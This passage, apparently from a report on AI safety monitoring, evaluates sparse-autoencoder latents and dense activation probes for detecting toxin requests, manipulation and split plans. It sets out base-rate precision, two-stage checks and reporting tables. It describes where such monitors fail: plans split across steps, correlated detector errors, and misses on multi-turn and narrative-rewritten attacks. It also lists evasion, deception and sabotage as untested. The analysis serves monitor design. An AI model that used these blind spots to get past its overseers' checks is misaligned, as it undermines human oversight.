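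For split plans, even the dense probe on activations fails, so the test is not evidence against the dictionary in particular. The company should first have a second person relabel a sample, then try other layers and probes that combine activations from the whole conversation. It could also have a language model read the conversation. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested a similar task, in which a monitor sees the early steps of a plan but not the first openly unethical one. A linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for Gemma 3 27B reading the text and 0.91 for people. Several other language models did worse than the probe, so the company would need to test the model it plans to use.

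### Why most alarms would be false

The dense probe for toxin requests catches 270 of the 300 positives and raises six false alarms on the 5,700 negatives. Its recall is therefore 90%, its false-alarm rate about 0.1%, and its precision on the test set 98%. Precision will be far lower in use, because only one message in 100,000 is a toxin request. If r is recall, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of messages that are true cases, then

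precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

A million messages include ten toxin requests, and the probe flags nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless messages, so only 9 of about 1,009 flagged messages, or 0.9%, are toxin requests. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap.

The 0.9% precision is uncertain, because six false alarms in 5,700 messages are compatible with a true rate from 0.04% to 0.23%, which puts precision between about 0.4% and 2.3%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about nine in a million. Supporting a rate that low would require testing roughly 333,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

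Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, about one in 800 of the invented company's alarms would be correct.

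The trap also affects more common problems. In an example from *PreAct-Bench*, 8% of requests are malicious and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the malicious requests and 90% of the harmless ones, yet only 44% of the requests it flags are malicious. The benchmark therefore reports this share, the precision, at a stated base rate, alongside the miss rate. None of the seven language models compared had both a miss rate of at most 25% on unethical plans and a precision of at least 70%.

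### What a second check changes

A second detector can examine only the messages that the first one flags. Suppose a language model confirms 90% of true cases and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. If the two detectors err independently, *Agentic Security* (2026) points out, their recalls multiply and so do their false-alarm rates. The results per million messages depend heavily on that condition:

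| Detector | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second check with independent errors | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Second check that confirms 20% of the probe's false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 4% |
| Second check that repeats every decision of the probe | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The third row is a realistic danger. The probe's false alarms will include many messages that are hard to classify, such as a chemistry student's question about toxins, and the language model may misclassify them too. A second check with a 1% error rate on ordinary traffic could have a much higher one on these messages, so the company has to measure its error rate on the probe's false alarms. Another probe on the same activations would probably share many of the first one's errors.

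The second check also lowers recall, from 90% to 81%. The company could offset this by lowering the probe's threshold. If the probe then caught 99% of toxin requests and flagged 1% of harmless messages, an independent second check would bring overall recall to 89%. About 100 false alarms would remain per million messages, and 8% of alarms would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. They use the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a language model. The second check can recover some cases that the probe would have missed. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

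The range of scores sent to the second check should depend on the base rate. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the cases closest to the median score go to the second check. With one true case in 100,000, nearly all messages near the median would be plainly harmless, so the company should instead choose a range around its alarm threshold.

### Four verdicts

The company should reject the dictionary for monitoring. It can monitor toxin requests and manipulation with dense probes and a second check, once it has measured how often the two detectors make the same mistakes. It has no working detector for split plans. Another company that wanted to sort messages by language could reasonably accept the same dictionary, though a dense probe would probably work too.

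Editing remains unproven, because none of the four published figures measures the effect of changing a latent. The dictionary has no good latent to change for toxin requests or split plans, and an edit to reduce manipulation would have to change many latents at once. Any edit's intended effect and side effects would need to be tested against those of prompting and fine-tuning.

Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that steering can show that a latent affects behaviour without showing that it is one of the model's basic units, so even a successful edit would leave that question open. A deletion that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the concept in several places. The company can accept the first uncertainty if it only wants to change the behaviour, but the second matters if it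 wants to conclude that the model does not use a concept.

The dictionary is acceptable for auditing as a source of leads if auditors confirm each lead by other means. The second training run helps because auditors can search both dictionaries and may find a latent in one that the other lacks.

The dictionary cannot show that something is absent. The best latent for toxin requests has a recall of 8%, so it would have a 43% chance (0.92¹⁰) of missing all of ten independent toxin requests. The company does not know the recall for concepts outside the list of 20.

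### A report that fits on one page

The company could record the evidence in two short tables. The first has a row for every concept, with the needed ones at the top:

| Concept | Best latent, F1 | Its recall (95% interval) | Best latent with a random encoder, F1 | Dense probe, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin requests | 0.12 | 8% (5–12%) | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Manipulation | 0.12 | 10% (7–14%) | 0.11 | 0.93 |
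| Split plans | 0.12 | 50% (44–56%) | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| French text | 0.92 | 90% (86–93%) | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.92 | 94% (91–96%) | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 15 other concepts | one row each | | | |

The intervals and baselines change how some of the scores look. The latent for split plans is active on half of the positives but also on about a third of the negatives, so its F1 is the same as the others'. French text and computer code have equal scores, but a random encoder does nearly as well on code, so only the French score is good evidence that training helped.

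The dense probe and the latents should come from the same model and layer, and the comparison should use the same training examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this design to compare lie detectors built on the activations of Gemma 2 27B with detectors built on its SAE latents, so a difference in scores cannot come from a difference between models.

The second table contains what a reader needs in order to use the first:

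| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What was tested | Model version, layer, dictionary, thresholds, and the rule for combining tokens |
| Summary figures | Explained variance 85%, L0 80, similarity between runs 0.82, coverage 0.80 |
| Test data | 300 positives and 5,700 negatives per concept, with their sources and the agreement between labellers |
| Worst case | Toxin requests in languages other than English: the best latent caught none of 60 |
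| Expected precision in use | Dense probe for toxin requests: 0.9% (0.4–2.3%) at one true case in 100,000; second check not yet measured |
| Not tested | Deliberate evasion, deception by the assistant, sabotage, side effects of edits |
| Verdicts | Monitoring: no. Editing: unproven. Auditing: for leads only. Claiming absence: no. |

The worst case needs its own entry because even a score for one concept is an average. The Gemini probe had a weighted error of 2.64% across all test sets, but it missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as narratives. The developers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so a company with other priorities would need the separate figures.

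### Comparison with published checklists

The closest published equivalent is a set of guidelines that Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They recommend checking a latent's recall to detect absorption, running the method on random baselines, reporting negative cases, and checking whether latents recur across training runs. The recall check would have exposed the invented dictionary's problem only if the tester had applied it to the three concepts the company needs.

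Korznikov and colleagues have a shorter checklist for new SAE designs, centered on comparing them with their three partly random baselines. They also ask developers to repeat the comparison with several random seeds where feasible. These steps test whether training improved the scores. The invented dictionary could easily pass them on most of its 17 good concepts, because the checklist does not include the user's own concepts. Klotz and colleagues recommend matching groups of latents to labels and then testing them on edited examples, and this step would be useful to add to the first table.

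Two other proposals concern the claims people make from such results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper recommends declaring the task, reporting the remaining error and its uncertainty, and testing against explicit alternatives such as a randomised network. Lin and Liu want papers with causal claims to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they examined most closely had a section for this. The company would need such a list before claiming that a latent explains the assistant's behaviour.

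Medicine has a more established model in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the minimum that a study of an AI diagnostic test should report. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, the guideline emphasises where the data came from, how people labelled it, and how the system performed on outside data. The one-page format covers the first two but not the third. The company could add a test on outside data by having another team collect and label a separate set of toxin requests.

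Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They illustrate this with an imaginary audit of a study in which researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that recognise heart attacks. The prompts and baselines are sound, and the auditors reproduce the main results. But the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent", and when the auditors measure its margin over "not urgent", several of the supposedly important parts have no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the study for clinical use until the researchers repeat it with a better measure.
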